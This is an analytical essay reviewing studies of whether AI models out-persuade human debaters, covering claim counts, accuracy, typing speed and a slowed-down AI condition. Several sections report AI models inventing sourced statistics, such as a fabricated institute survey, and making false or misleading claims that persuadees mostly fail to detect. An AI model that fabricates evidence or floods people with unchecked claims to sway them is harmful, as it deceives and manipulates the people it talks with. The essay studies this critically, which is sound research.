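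The study randomly assigned access to the AI, but participants chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may already have written differently. To avoid this problem, Abdulhai and colleagues ran a second test in which three AI models revised 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. When asked for a general revision, the models cut the share of pronouns by 40% to 60% and moved the essays away from first-person accounts towards formal, analytical prose.

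Heavy users of GPT-4o-mini included more statistics in their essays on money and happiness, but the proportion of essays that took no side was 69% higher among them than among people without AI. The model was helping with an essay rather than trying to persuade anyone, so this result is little evidence of how it would behave as a persuader.

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, found a similar contrast in everyday advice when they compared AI replies with replies people had posted on Reddit about the same topics. The humans tended to use more appeals to negative emotion and more testimony from non-experts.

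### Does a factual style persuade better?

AI had no persuasive advantage over people in written messages of similar length. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a single message and rated it again. Two of the experiments compared messages from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 with messages from ordinary people. In the first of those two, the writer of the most persuasive human message won $100.

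| Policy | Effect of AI messages | Effect of human messages | AI minus human (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 3.6 points | 3.4 points | 0.3 (−1.6 to 2.1) |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.8 points | 2.4 points | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) |

The AI and human messages persuaded about equally, but readers rated the AI authors as better informed (by 3.6 points), more logical (3.5 points) and less angry (7.3 points), and the human authors as more inclined to tell stories (9.4 points). About 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it, so these ratings weren't simply a reaction to a machine.

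A count of word types backs up the readers' impressions. The AI messages scored 83 on a scale of analytical language, compared with 59 for the human ones. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 0.66% of the human text and almost none of the AI text.

Bai and colleagues also estimated how much each impression contributed to persuasion. AI gained 0.40 points relative to humans from seeming to use facts and evidence, and 0.38 from seeming to reason logically. Humans gained 0.60 points from seeming unique and 0.72 from seeming original. If these estimates are right, AI's factual style did help, but humans made up the difference by seeming more unique and original.

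The estimates are shaky, though. Readers rated the authors after reading the messages, so someone who had just changed their mind may have decided that the author must be well informed. The difference in how unique the authors seemed was also not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing twelve traits.

The finding that the two sides were equally persuasive is more secure, and it shows that sounding more factual need not make AI more persuasive. It doesn't show that the number of claims is unimportant. The AI messages averaged 237 words and the human ones 200, a far smaller gap than the nearly fivefold one between AI and the coached debaters. Nobody counted the claims, but with messages so similar in length, the number probably didn't differ much. GPT-3 was also a much weaker model than those in the expert contest study, which may be another reason it wasn't more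 persuasive than the humans.

The GPT-4 debates described earlier fit the same pattern. According to Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*, GPT-4 relied heavily on logical reasoning in its short messages, but it had no clear lead over human debaters when it lacked personal details about its opponents.

### Specificity in live conversation

A claim can cite statistics or expert opinion and still be vague. "Studies show that free buses save money" appeals to expert evidence without naming a study, a place or an amount. To compare specificity directly, researchers would have to count the numbers, dates and named sources in both the human and the AI messages from a live contest. No published study of a live contest appears to include these counts, so researchers have measured specificity less well than claim volume.

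In the reasoning contest between GPT-5 and human advisors, Jones and colleagues found that GPT-5 used mathematics in 59% of its conversations and humans in 13%. A calculation commits the persuader to particular numbers, so this is the closest measure of specificity, though a rough one. GPT-5 also appealed more often to general principles, such as scientific laws, and to analogies.

Much of that gap could come from length. A conversation counted as mathematical whether it contained one calculation or ten, and GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the humans'. If the humans had written four times as much, with calculations scattered at random through their text, about 43% of their conversations (1 − 0.87⁴) would have included at least one. That is still below GPT-5's 59%, but much closer. A calculation is also often the best argument in a reasoning puzzle, so the same advisors might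 have argued very differently about immigration or taxes.

Someone with access to the lists of claims from the levers study and the expert contest study could run a better test by counting the details in them. The claim counter in the levers study was instructed to keep any place, date or source attached to a claim, and the expert contest study used a similar method on both sides. Outsiders mostly can't run this test, because Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't share the rest because the conversations often contain personal data and developers could use them to train more persuasive AI.

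No one has yet counted how many of each side's claims are specific, so AI's claims may be less specific on average than a debater's. A person with room for only three or four claims may pick the ones with the most striking figures. AI could still mention a greater number of specific facts in total, because it makes so many more claims.

### Specific details can be invented

A precise figure makes a claim easier to check, but few people check claims during a chat, and an AI can make up a figure as easily as it can recall one. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) tested whether invented statistics help an AI persuade. Their 33 participants completed 198 trials on topics such as space tourism and the cost of prescription drugs. In some trials they debated GPT-4o-mini for three rounds, and in others they read a short argument by a human or the AI.

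One version of the AI had instructions to use realistic-looking statistics with sources, and permission to invent them if it couldn't find real ones. Another received the participant's age, job, personality scores and other personal details. A "mixed" version used three AI agents: one suggested how to approach the participant, one supplied statistics to fit that approach, and one wrote the reply. In one debate, the statistics agent cited a survey by a "Digital Safety Institute" in which 62% of social media users said that moderation led to healthier discussion. It added that this produced 2.3 times more engagement.

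Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7 before and after.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the persuader's side | Share who moved that way |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with ordinary AI | 0.78 ± 0.46 | 42.7% ± 17.1 |
| Debate with AI using statistics | 0.82 ± 0.45 | 43.5% ± 16.9 |
| Debate with AI using personal details | 0.48 ± 0.47 | 34.0% ± 16.9 |
| Debate with mixed AI | 1.15 ± 0.45 | 51.0% ± 17.0 |
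| Human-written argument | 0.83 ± 0.46 | 32.1% ± 16.3 |
| AI-written argument | 0.72 ± 0.46 | 45.9% ± 17.1 |

Invented statistics alone made almost no difference. Timm and colleagues suggest that the AI often picked figures that meant little to the person it was debating. For example, one participant wanted companies to disclose more about their climate effects, and the AI replied with statistics on what disclosure would cost the companies. The mixed version did best, perhaps because it chose statistics to suit the participant.

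The margins of error are too wide to rank the versions with confidence because there were so few participants. The mixed version also differed from the ordinary one in several ways, so the statistics may not be the reason it scored higher. No human took part in a live debate, so the gap between 51% and 32% may reflect the difference between a tailored conversation and a fixed text as well as the difference between an AI and a human.

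The experiment shows that a widely available model will readily produce precise, sourced but false statistics when told it is allowed to. A high specificity score would therefore not show that a persuader knew more. Any count of numbers and named sources would also need an accuracy check.

### How accurate are the two sides?

In the expert contest study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely between models, with some more accurate on average than the human groups and others far less accurate. The main text doesn't give a rate for each model or group, so it doesn't show how large the differences were.

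The "information" prompt may have made AI less accurate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the accuracy of GPT-4o's claims fell from roughly 80% to 60% when researchers prompted it to deliver facts. David Rand of MIT, one of the researchers, told the magazine that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. He thinks an AI that has to produce a great many facts eventually runs out of good ones and uses worse ones.

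If that is right, accuracy tends to fall as the number of claims rises, but the number of true claims can still grow. Suppose that 60% of the 37 claims in an average AI conversation were accurate. The persuadee would hear about 22 accurate claims and 15 inaccurate ones. A coached debater made between four and five claims altogether, so even a perfectly accurate debater would supply only about a fifth as many true claims. An AI that was 90% accurate would still make almost four false claims per conversation, nearly as many as all the debater's claims. Someone who talks with an AI is therefore likely to hear more true claims and more false ones than someone who talks with a human.

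Jones and colleagues give separate figures for humans and AI. They read sample conversations and drew up a list of 14 features, including false statements and misleading ones, which are technically true but point towards the wrong answer. Two of the researchers tested the list by independently labelling a set of conversations, and GPT-5.5 then labelled all 3,563 conversations from the four experiments.

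The two researchers agreed reasonably well on most features. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.36 for misleading statements and between 0.48 and 0.86 for every other feature. GPT-5.5 agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other.

The table shows the share of conversations with at least one false statement when GPT-5 and humans did the same task.

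| Answer the advisor had to argue for | GPT-5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.8% | 35% |
| Incorrect | 96% | 88% |

When arguing for the correct answer, humans were about seven times as likely as GPT-5 to say something false. GPT-5 also wrote longer messages, so the gap in errors per word must be even larger. When GPT-5 made a mistake, it usually got one detail wrong in an otherwise sound argument. Nearly half of the 23 conversations in which it did so were about whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one. In one, GPT-5 put the height of Mount Everest at that scale at 0.15 mm, almost four times the correct figure of 0.04 mm. Humans were more likely to invent a fact, such as that Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Jones and colleagues couldn't tell whether these were honest mistakes or attempts to strengthen a true answer.

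The figures for incorrect answers are weaker evidence about accuracy, because it is hard to argue for a wrong answer without saying something false. GPT-5 was also explicitly allowed to make false claims. The human advisors' slightly lower rate isn't necessarily a sign of honesty, because in 9.1% of their conversations they didn't argue for the answer they had received, mostly when that answer was wrong.

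Misleading statements appeared in 37% of AI conversations and 25% of human ones, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The AI figure covers all four experiments, in which AI had to defend a wrong answer about half the time. Humans took part only in the last experiment and had to defend a wrong answer in about a quarter of their conversations. Given how often the two researchers disagreed about what was misleading, the evidence doesn't show which side misled people more.

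These results probably make AI look better than it would in the expert contest. The human advisors had no time to prepare, while the debaters had about eight hours of paid research on topics they had chosen themselves. GPT-5 was also working on well-known kinds of problem, where a capable model can work out the answer. To make an accurate claim about the effects of a particular UK policy, a model has to recall the right figure, which it can't work out by reasoning.

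### Do persuadees notice false claims?

People mostly don't notice when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. After each conversation in the expert contest study, persuadees rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues compared these ratings with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounts for only about a quarter of 1% of the variation in the ratings.

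Persuadees' feeling that they had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, and changes in their attitudes were about as strongly associated with both. The feeling of learning is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has become better informed. It seems to rise with the amount of information a person receives, whether or not it is true.

Jones and colleagues found something similar when they didn't tell participants whether their answers were right. In their second experiment, an AI advisor argued for either the correct answer or the wrong one on four questions in a row. On the fifth question, the advisor that had always been right persuaded 90% of participants to change their answer. The one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%, even though participants rated it as wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

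People can resist falsehoods when they know the subject. In the contest between GPT-5 and humans, where participants had been confident about their original answers, advisors on the fifth question had more success with the truth:

| Advisor | Persuaded people of a correct answer | Persuaded people of an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |
| Humans | 65% | 33% |

The drop was statistically clear for humans and borderline for GPT-5, although the two drops didn't differ significantly. Human advisors did worst, at 26%, when they argued for a wrong answer they had initially rejected. They may have sounded unconvinced or struggled to find an argument.

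Across all four experiments, arguing for the correct answer helped AI more when participants were more confident at the start. Among participants who began 50% confident in their answer, AI was only about 1 percentage point more successful when it argued for a correct answer than for an incorrect one. Among those who began 90% confident, the difference was about 17 points. This suggests that people catch false claims mainly by comparing them with what they already know, and that false claims don't sound different enough from true ones to be recognized without that knowledge.

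Most people have little background knowledge for judging a policy statistic. Someone who has never read about bus fares can't tell whether passenger numbers in some town rose by 38% or by 8%, and has no time to look it up before the next message arrives. So a persuader that runs out of good evidence can use bad evidence with few consequences, at least within a single conversation. Humans can do this too, but they still have to think up each false claim and type it out.

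## Why do humans make fewer claims, even when paid and prepared?

Typing speed is probably the main reason human persuaders made fewer claims than AI in the expert contest study. At their usual pace, the debaters would need almost an hour to write what AI wrote in an average conversation. Strategy also mattered, because the researchers told AI to lead with facts, while most humans relied on something else. Lack of effort or preparation is a weaker explanation for the debaters, but it may be a good one for the humans in the quiz study, who had less to gain.

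### Pay and effort

People who aren't trying hard tend to write short, vague messages, so a low claim count could reflect weak incentives. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to avoid this by offering most of the human groups large prizes and time to prepare.

| | Random laypeople | Selected laypeople | Professional canvassers | Elite debaters | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | £12 | £24 | £140 | £30 | £30 |
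| Prizes | £10 for the top 10% | £250 to £1,000 for the top four | £250 to £1,000 for the top four | £250 to £1,000 for the top four | £250 to £1,000 for the top four |
| Average bonus per conversation | None | £8 | None | £8.50 | £10 |
| Advance notice | None | 4 days | 7 days | 21 days | About 6 weeks |
| Paid research | None | None | None | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Practice conversations | None | 13 | None | 5 | 25 |

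The coached debaters are the elite debaters who came back for the second experiment. Their notice, research and practice figures are running totals, so the 16 hours include eight hours of coaching.

For each conversation, persuaders earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by how persuasive they were relative to AI, so someone half as persuasive as AI would have earned £7.50. This gave them a reason to keep improving even if they had no hope of winning a prize. The elite debaters made about £159 each from these bonuses, on top of their hourly pay.

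Tiredness doesn't seem to have held the human persuaders back either. They often had several conversations in a row, but Hackenburg and colleagues found they were as effective in later conversations as in earlier ones.

None of this measures effort directly. The researchers didn't vary pay within a group, so we can't tell how many claims the debaters would have made if they had been paid more or less. The canvassers earned almost six times as much per hour as the selected laypeople and were no more persuasive, but they also had a different background and no bonus per conversation.

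The incentives in the quiz study were much smaller. Liu and colleagues paid each participant £5 for about half an hour and gave a £10 bonus to the 50 most persuasive of the 354 human persuaders. The bonus averaged £1.41 per persuader, spread over ten questions. Participants' messages to the researchers suggested that they saw £10 as a significant sum, but writing one more sentence on one question would have barely improved anyone's chances of winning it.

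These persuaders also had time to write more. The quiz kept each pair on a question for at least two minutes, and the human persuaders averaged 14 words per question. A debater in the expert contest would have written that much in about 25 seconds. The persuaders spent some of the two minutes waiting for the quiz taker to reply, but slow typing can hardly explain such short messages.

Humans may make fewer claims partly because they know fewer relevant facts. Human persuaders and AI both received the correct answers to the trivia questions, but the humans had to recall any supporting facts from memory because the rules banned web searches. In one of Liu and colleagues' published example chats, a human trying to convince someone that Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* simply claimed to know the artist well. On the same question, Claude described the distorted face and orange sky, and added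 that the painting had sold for about 120 million at auction.

Persuaders who don't know the facts can still make claims, though, because they can invent them. Another human in the examples, who had to argue that Darwin did not sail on the *Beagle*, made up a ship called the *Terrier* and said it was named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Most quiz persuaders could presumably have invented details like this, but their messages were short, which suggests that they rarely did.

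### What did the debaters know?

It is harder to argue that the debaters were short of facts. They voted to use the policy stances they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other human group then had to argue for the same ones. They also had eight hours of paid research, or about 48 minutes for each of the ten issues. A person with nine years of competitive debating experience should know more than three facts about the state pension age after reading about it for 48 minutes.

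Even prepared debaters may have lacked a relevant fact when they needed it. For example, a persuadee might object to a higher pension age because their parent works on building sites. A debater who has prepared figures on government spending then has to remember something relevant, look it up or change the subject. An AI can usually respond to any objection with a relevant claim, although the accuracy results showed that the claim may not be true.

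The debaters also didn't know which approach worked best. They each held about five practice conversations with real persuadees before the first experiment, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell them how much they had changed anyone's views. The selected laypeople learned only whether they had reached the next round of their tournament. Both groups could get used to the chat window, but they couldn't find out whether statistics worked better than stories.

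### What coaching changed

In the second experiment, the debaters got that feedback. Forty-three of the 56 returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with the AI and read the prompt the researchers had given it. They could also review their own conversations from the first experiment, each marked with how far the other person's attitude had shifted. At any point in a conversation, they could see what the AI would have written in their place. They then argued for the same stances again, with the same pay and prizes.

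After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims per conversation, and both increases were statistically clear. They had evidently not been making as many claims as they could in the first experiment. The rewards had not increased, which suggests that a lack of know-how had limited the debaters more than a lack of motivation.

Coaching made much less difference to how persuasive they were. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 pp, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the true change could be zero or a slight decline. AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 pp, but this seems to be partly because AI did slightly worse in the second experiment.

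The debaters' small improvement is consistent with the idea that claims drive persuasion. They made about 50% more claims, but because they started from about three, that was only 1.6 extra. At the levers study's rate of 0.30 pp per claim, 1.6 extra claims should add about 0.5 pp, which is well inside the interval. The experiment could not have distinguished an effect of that size from no effect.

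The design also makes it hard to tell what the coaching itself achieved, because no group of debaters returned without it. Some of the extra claims may have come from the 20 or so conversations each debater had already held in the first experiment. The 13 who didn't return might also have responded differently. The experiment does show that a highly skilled person can study the AI for eight hours, see exactly what it would have said, and still make only between four and five claims in a conversation.

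### Different instructions, different strategies

AI and humans were trying to do slightly different things. Every AI model in the attitude experiments had the information prompt, but the humans chose their own approach, and in 71% of their conversations they said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts.

Part of the gap in claims therefore comes from the researchers' instructions to the AI. The levers study shows roughly how large that part could be. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than two and a half times as many claims with the information prompt as with the others, some of which called for the stories, moral appeals and listening that most of the humans preferred. If the models in the expert contest responded to prompts in the same way, they would have made fewer than 15 claims without the information prompt (37 ÷ 2.5), instead of 37. That is at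 most about three times as many as the coached debaters made, instead of eight times. This estimate applies one model's ratio to six others, so it could be far off, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from the instructions.

The information prompt isn't the only reason AI writes long messages. In the quiz study, Claude was told that time was limited and that its messages should be "very concise and straight to the point", but it still wrote almost five times as many words as the human persuaders. This comparison measures words rather than claims.

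Human conversations that led with information were no more persuasive than the others. If facts are what persuade people, these conversations should have been more persuasive, so the result is some evidence against the claims explanation, though there are several ways to reconcile the two.

The persuaders picked their own strategies, so they may have turned to facts when they met a well-informed or stubborn opponent, who would have been harder to persuade by any method. People's descriptions of their strategy also match what they typed only loosely. And a human who leads with facts may not make many more factual claims than one who tells stories. At the levers study's rate, a difference of two claims would mean a gain of only 0.6 pp. A gain that small could easily go unnoticed in the coaching comparison, which had about 1,000 conversations on each side and a margin of error of ±1.5 pp.

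The result counts more against the idea that humans lost because they chose the wrong strategy. If leading with facts helps a human only a little, telling every debater to do it would probably not have closed the gap with AI. The preference for stories and listening may even have been sensible, because a good question takes ten words to type, while a statistic with its source and context may take 30 and has to be remembered correctly. On this view, humans avoid facts partly because they are slow to write, so strategy and speed aren't really separate explanations.

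An experiment could separate them by giving the information prompt to some of the humans and letting some of the AI persuaders choose their own approach. The expert contest had neither group. The coached debaters came closest to the first, since they had read the AI's prompt, but they were free to ignore it.

### Typing speed and the rules of the chat

In the first experiment, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, or 34 words a minute. That time includes reading the other person's message and deciding what to say, so their typing speed alone is faster. The AI replied with an average of 294 words in under a second.

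AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation. At 34 words a minute, a debater would need about 56 minutes to write that much, four times the length of the median conversation. A persuadee waiting more than eight minutes for each reply would probably have left. Debaters making close to their usual number of claims per word could not have matched AI's 37 claims, however much they knew or were paid.

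The coached debaters could have made more claims than they did, though, since Constrained AI made about 12 under a similar limit. Throughput therefore explains roughly 25 of the 32 more claims that ordinary AI made than the coached debaters, but not the other seven.

The information prompt is one likely reason for the remaining difference, since Constrained AI was still instructed to lead with facts. Another is that the AI thinks faster. A human debater has 95 seconds to read, think of a suitable fact, phrase it and type it. Constrained AI had its reply almost at once, and the platform delayed sending it to match the human pace.

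The chat platform slowed the humans further. To keep out AI-generated text, Hackenburg and colleagues banned copying and pasting and prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. They acknowledge that the ban on pasting may have slowed humans compared with settings where they can use prepared answers.

The ban on typing while waiting probably mattered less than it seems. Coached debaters averaged 4.7 turns and about 95 seconds per message, so they spent around seven and a half minutes writing, roughly half of a typical 14-minute conversation. If they could also have typed during the other half, they might have doubled their output to about 570 words. At the same number of claims per word, they would have made about nine claims, still only a quarter of the AI's total. This estimate is generous, because they couldn't have finished a reply before seeing the message it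 answered.

Letting debaters paste prepared text could have made a much bigger difference. They knew the issues three weeks in advance, and most people who oppose a policy raise one of a few familiar objections. A debater with a 300-word answer ready for each objection, full of checked figures, could have sent as much text as AI almost as quickly. Prepared answers would fit each person less well than a reply written for them, and a persuadee might notice that they sounded canned. But a campaign that trains volunteers to answer text messages could easily do this, and a platform could allow it in an experiment by having debaters write their answers under supervision beforehand. The debaters had to compose every sentence during the chat, so their low claim counts may be a poor guide to what they could do if they could paste from their notes.

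## Does the advantage vanish when AI must write like a human?

AI lost its whole lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages about as short as a debater's and send them about as slowly. This is the closest we have to a causal test of the claims explanation, because the researchers randomly assigned the people being persuaded to ordinary AI, the limited version or a coached debater. But the limits changed message length, reply time and the number of claims together, so we can't tell which mattered. The limited AI also made more than twice as many claims as the debaters but was no more persuasive, which counts against the idea that the number of claims determines who persuades better.

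### How to slow down an AI

The second experiment included a constrained AI alongside the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues based its limits on how the debaters had written in the first experiment, before coaching, targeting an average of 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply. The platform held back each finished reply for a random delay drawn from a bell curve with the extremes cut off.

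Length was harder to control than delay, because the researchers could only ask the models for short messages. When they asked for messages near the target, some models regularly wrote too much and others too little. Cutting each message off at the 51st word would have left broken sentences. Instead, the researchers let individual messages vary and steered each model's average. Every day they worked out how long its messages had been so far, and gave it a new target that would bring its final average into line:

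target = (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's own average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations that the researchers have already collected. Suppose that E is 51 words and that a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is:

(51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 27 ÷ 0.6 = 45 words

If the model then averages 45 words over the remaining 60%, its final average is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51. A model that had averaged only 40 words would get a target of 58.

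Models don't follow the new target exactly either, so the researchers recalculated it daily. If the wordy model averages 52 words against a 45-word target while completing another 10% of its conversations that day, its overall average drops to 58.4 words and its next target to about 44. The corrections get larger towards the end. A model still averaging 60 words with 80% of its conversations done would have to write 15-word messages from then on.

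The method therefore matches the two sides on average, but not conversation by conversation. One persuadee might have received 60-word messages and another 40-word messages from the same model. The final average across models was 55 words, slightly over the target but close to the 54 words Hackenburg and colleagues report for the uncoached debaters.

### A tie with the coached debaters

The table compares the three kinds of persuader in the second experiment. The words per conversation and the debaters' claim count are estimates, calculated as before.

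| | Ordinary AI | Constrained AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Time per reply | Under 1 second | 92 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Turns | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Words per conversation | About 1,910 | About 350 | About 280 |
| Claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 | About 4.6 |
| Persuasive effect compared with ordinary AI | – | −4.2 pp | −4.1 pp |

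Ordinary AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 percentage points, while Constrained AI's lead was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Even at the upper end of that interval, Constrained AI would have kept less than half of ordinary AI's lead.

Ordinary AI also beat Constrained AI by 4.2 pp (2.8 to 5.5). This is the most direct estimate of how much the limits reduced the AI's persuasiveness, because both persuaders were AI, so the comparison doesn't depend on any special talents of the debaters.

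Constrained AI was still a strong persuader, even though it made two-thirds fewer claims than ordinary AI. The coached debaters moved attitudes by 9.7 pp, so Constrained AI must have moved them by about as much, which is roughly 70% of ordinary AI's effect.

Constrained AI may even have been slightly more persuasive than the uncoached debaters whose pace it copied. Ordinary AI beat those debaters by 6.0 pp in the first experiment, and it beat Constrained AI by 4.2 pp in the second, which would put Constrained AI 1.8 pp ahead of the debaters. But this comparison crosses two experiments, and its rough interval runs from just below zero to 3.7 pp. It is therefore safer to say that Constrained AI tied with coached debaters than that it tied with debaters in general.

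Constrained AI lost its lead even though its conversations lasted as many turns as ordinary AI's. This rules out the simple explanation that AI leads because it keeps people talking for longer.

*gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, an essay by someone with about eight years in the sport, calls the overall picture mixed. AI beats elite debaters when both sides have equal time, but not when they have equal speed and message length, and the essay leaves open which comparison is fair. AI without these limits is the better guide to who would win a real text conversation, since a campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot to typing speed. The constrained version is useful for working out where the lead comes from.

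### What did persuadees notice?

Hackenburg and colleagues predicted how the limits would change persuadees' impressions. If AI wins by supplying information, slowing it down should mostly make it seem less informative and have less effect on how warm or likeable it seems. The researchers could check this because persuadees had rated their partners on 0–100 scales after each conversation.

| Persuadees' rating | Constrained AI compared with ordinary AI |
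|---|---|
| Strength of the partner's arguments | About −11.8 points |
| How much they learned | About −11.8 points |
| Feeling understood | −6.8 points |
| Enjoyment | −6.4 points |
| How human the partner seemed | +7.5 points |

The two ratings of information fell most, as predicted, but the ratings of warmth fell more than half as much, so the limits affected more than information. A 55-word message has less room to acknowledge what someone has said, and waiting a minute and a half for each reply is dull.

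People who have been persuaded may also rate everything about their partner more highly. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility about their donation experiment, where participants rated AI above the canvassers on all 14 items about how their partner had tried to persuade them. This tendency could explain part of every drop in the table, but it can't easily explain why the ratings for learning and argument strength fell almost twice as far as the others. That difference still gives some support to the information account.

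AI constrained to write like a human seemed more human than ordinary AI but was less persuasive, so ordinary AI's advantage can't come from passing as a person.

### Length, delay and claims changed together

The experiment shows that how fast AI produces text affects how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that this speed is probably the source of AI's advantage. The result doesn't by itself show that AI wins by making more factual claims, because Constrained AI differed from ordinary AI in several ways that might each affect persuasion.

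The delay might have mattered by itself, but research on chatbots is mixed on whether a delay helps or hurts. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The site usually showed an answer as the model wrote it, but sometimes showed a stored answer all at once. Among votes that picked a winner, the same text won 57% when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared instantly, so an instant reply can evidently look worse than a slower one.

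However, waiting longer for the text to appear brought no detectable benefit, and each doubling of the wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) also found that slower replies from virtual characters lowered people's trust and their willingness to continue.

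A short pause may still make a chatbot seem more thoughtful. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds before the first word of a reply. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than people who waited longer. These are all judgments of quality, trust or patience rather than changes of opinion. The longest wait was also less than a quarter of Constrained AI's 92 seconds. That delay could have helped or hurt Constrained AI, and nobody has measured which.

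Delay also gives persuadees more time to think. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, someone talking to ordinary AI would spend about eight minutes reading its messages and almost no time waiting for them. With Constrained AI, they would read for about a minute and a half and wait for nearly ten minutes, long enough to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to evaluate its claims and argue back. If so, making many claims works partly by keeping people busy, and long delays would make even a very well-informed persuader less effective.

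Longer messages could also help for reasons other than the claims in them. They leave room to explain an argument and answer an objection fully, and they can make the persuader look well prepared. *Just the Facts*, a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, gives some reason to doubt that length alone is enough. It randomly assigned believers to versions of GPT-4 with different instructions, including a "Concise" version told to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive, and measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

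| Version of the AI | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,226 | 26 | 10.9 points |
| Told to inform, not persuade | 1,340 | 33 | 11.6 points |
| Concise | 588 | 18 | 13.8 points |
| No Facts | 829 | 7 | 3.8 points |

The Concise version wrote less than half as much as the standard one but kept most of the facts, and it was not detectably less persuasive. The No Facts version was much less persuasive than the Concise one despite writing 40% more, so extra words did little without facts.

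This is the best available evidence for separating the effect of words from the effect of claims, but it has two weaknesses. The No Facts prompt also banned reasoning and alternative explanations, so the AI lost its good arguments along with its facts. The experiment could also reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points between the standard version and the others, so it could have missed a loss as large as the 4.2 pp in the expert contest.

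### Why did 12 claims only tie with five?

If making more claims makes a persuader more effective, Constrained AI, which averaged 12 claims, should have been more persuasive than the coached debaters, who averaged 4.6. The size of the expected lead depends on how much each extra claim adds to persuasion. The estimates below are calculated from the published averages, not taken from Hackenburg and colleagues.

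A natural assumption is that each claim adds less than the one before, so that going from 5 claims to 10 has the same effect as going from 20 to 40. This is a logarithmic scale, which Hackenburg and colleagues also use when they compare claims with persuasion. The fall from 37 claims to 12 then gives a price for each doubling:

37 ÷ 12 ≈ 3.1, which is 1.62 doublings

4.2 pp ÷ 1.62 ≈ 2.6 pp per doubling

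The constrained AI made 12 factual claims to the debaters' 4.6, which is about 2.6 times as many, or 1.38 doublings. At 2.6 percentage points per doubling, it should have led by about 3.6 points.

Comparing the coached debaters directly with ordinary AI gives a lower estimate. They were three doublings and 4.1 pp apart, or about 1.4 pp per doubling, which implies a lead of about 1.9 pp for Constrained AI. The observed lead was 0.0 pp, and even the top of its interval, 1.6 pp, was below both estimates.

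Rounding in the published averages doesn't explain this. Even with the largest possible rounding errors, the first estimate stays between 3.2 and 4.1 pp and the second between 1.8 and 2.0 pp. Chance is harder to rule out because the effect per doubling is uncertain, but it is an unlikely explanation if the claim counts are right. Combining the published intervals, and treating the errors in the three groups as independent, gives the smaller estimate, a shortfall of 1.9 pp, a rough interval of 0.6 to 3.2 pp.

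The puzzle depends on the logarithmic scale. If every claim had the same effect, each of the 25 claims that Constrained AI dropped would account for 0.17 pp. Its 7.4 extra claims over the debaters would then produce a lead of only 1.2 pp, which is within the interval.

But if claims have equal value, their number can't explain most of the gap between the coached debaters and the random laypeople. The debaters moved people by 9.7 pp and the laypeople by 4.7 pp, a gap of 5 pp. The debaters made fewer than five claims in total, so at 0.17 pp each, claims could explain less than 1 pp of that gap. The rest would have to come from something else, such as skill. On either scale, the number of claims leaves part of the results unexplained.

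The debaters may have persuaded people more with each claim. Someone with years of competitive experience may pick the fact that matters most to the persuadee, or ask a question that makes a single fact more effective. If this skill was worth 2 to 4 percentage points, it would have cancelled out the advantage Constrained AI got from making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues' results neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

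The claim counter may also have missed some of the debaters' claims, since nobody has checked it on hurriedly typed text. If the debaters made about eight claims per conversation, the steeper estimate of Constrained AI's expected lead would shrink from 3.6 to 1.6 pp, just inside the interval. That would mean the counter missed about two in every five of their claims, which is a lot but not absurd.

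The third possibility is that claims explain only part of the 4.2 pp that AI lost under the limits, and message length and delay explain the rest. If claims explained 45% of the loss or less, the expected lead would again be at most 1.6 pp. This seems the most likely of the three, because an 80% cut in message length and a 90-second wait probably had effects of their own.

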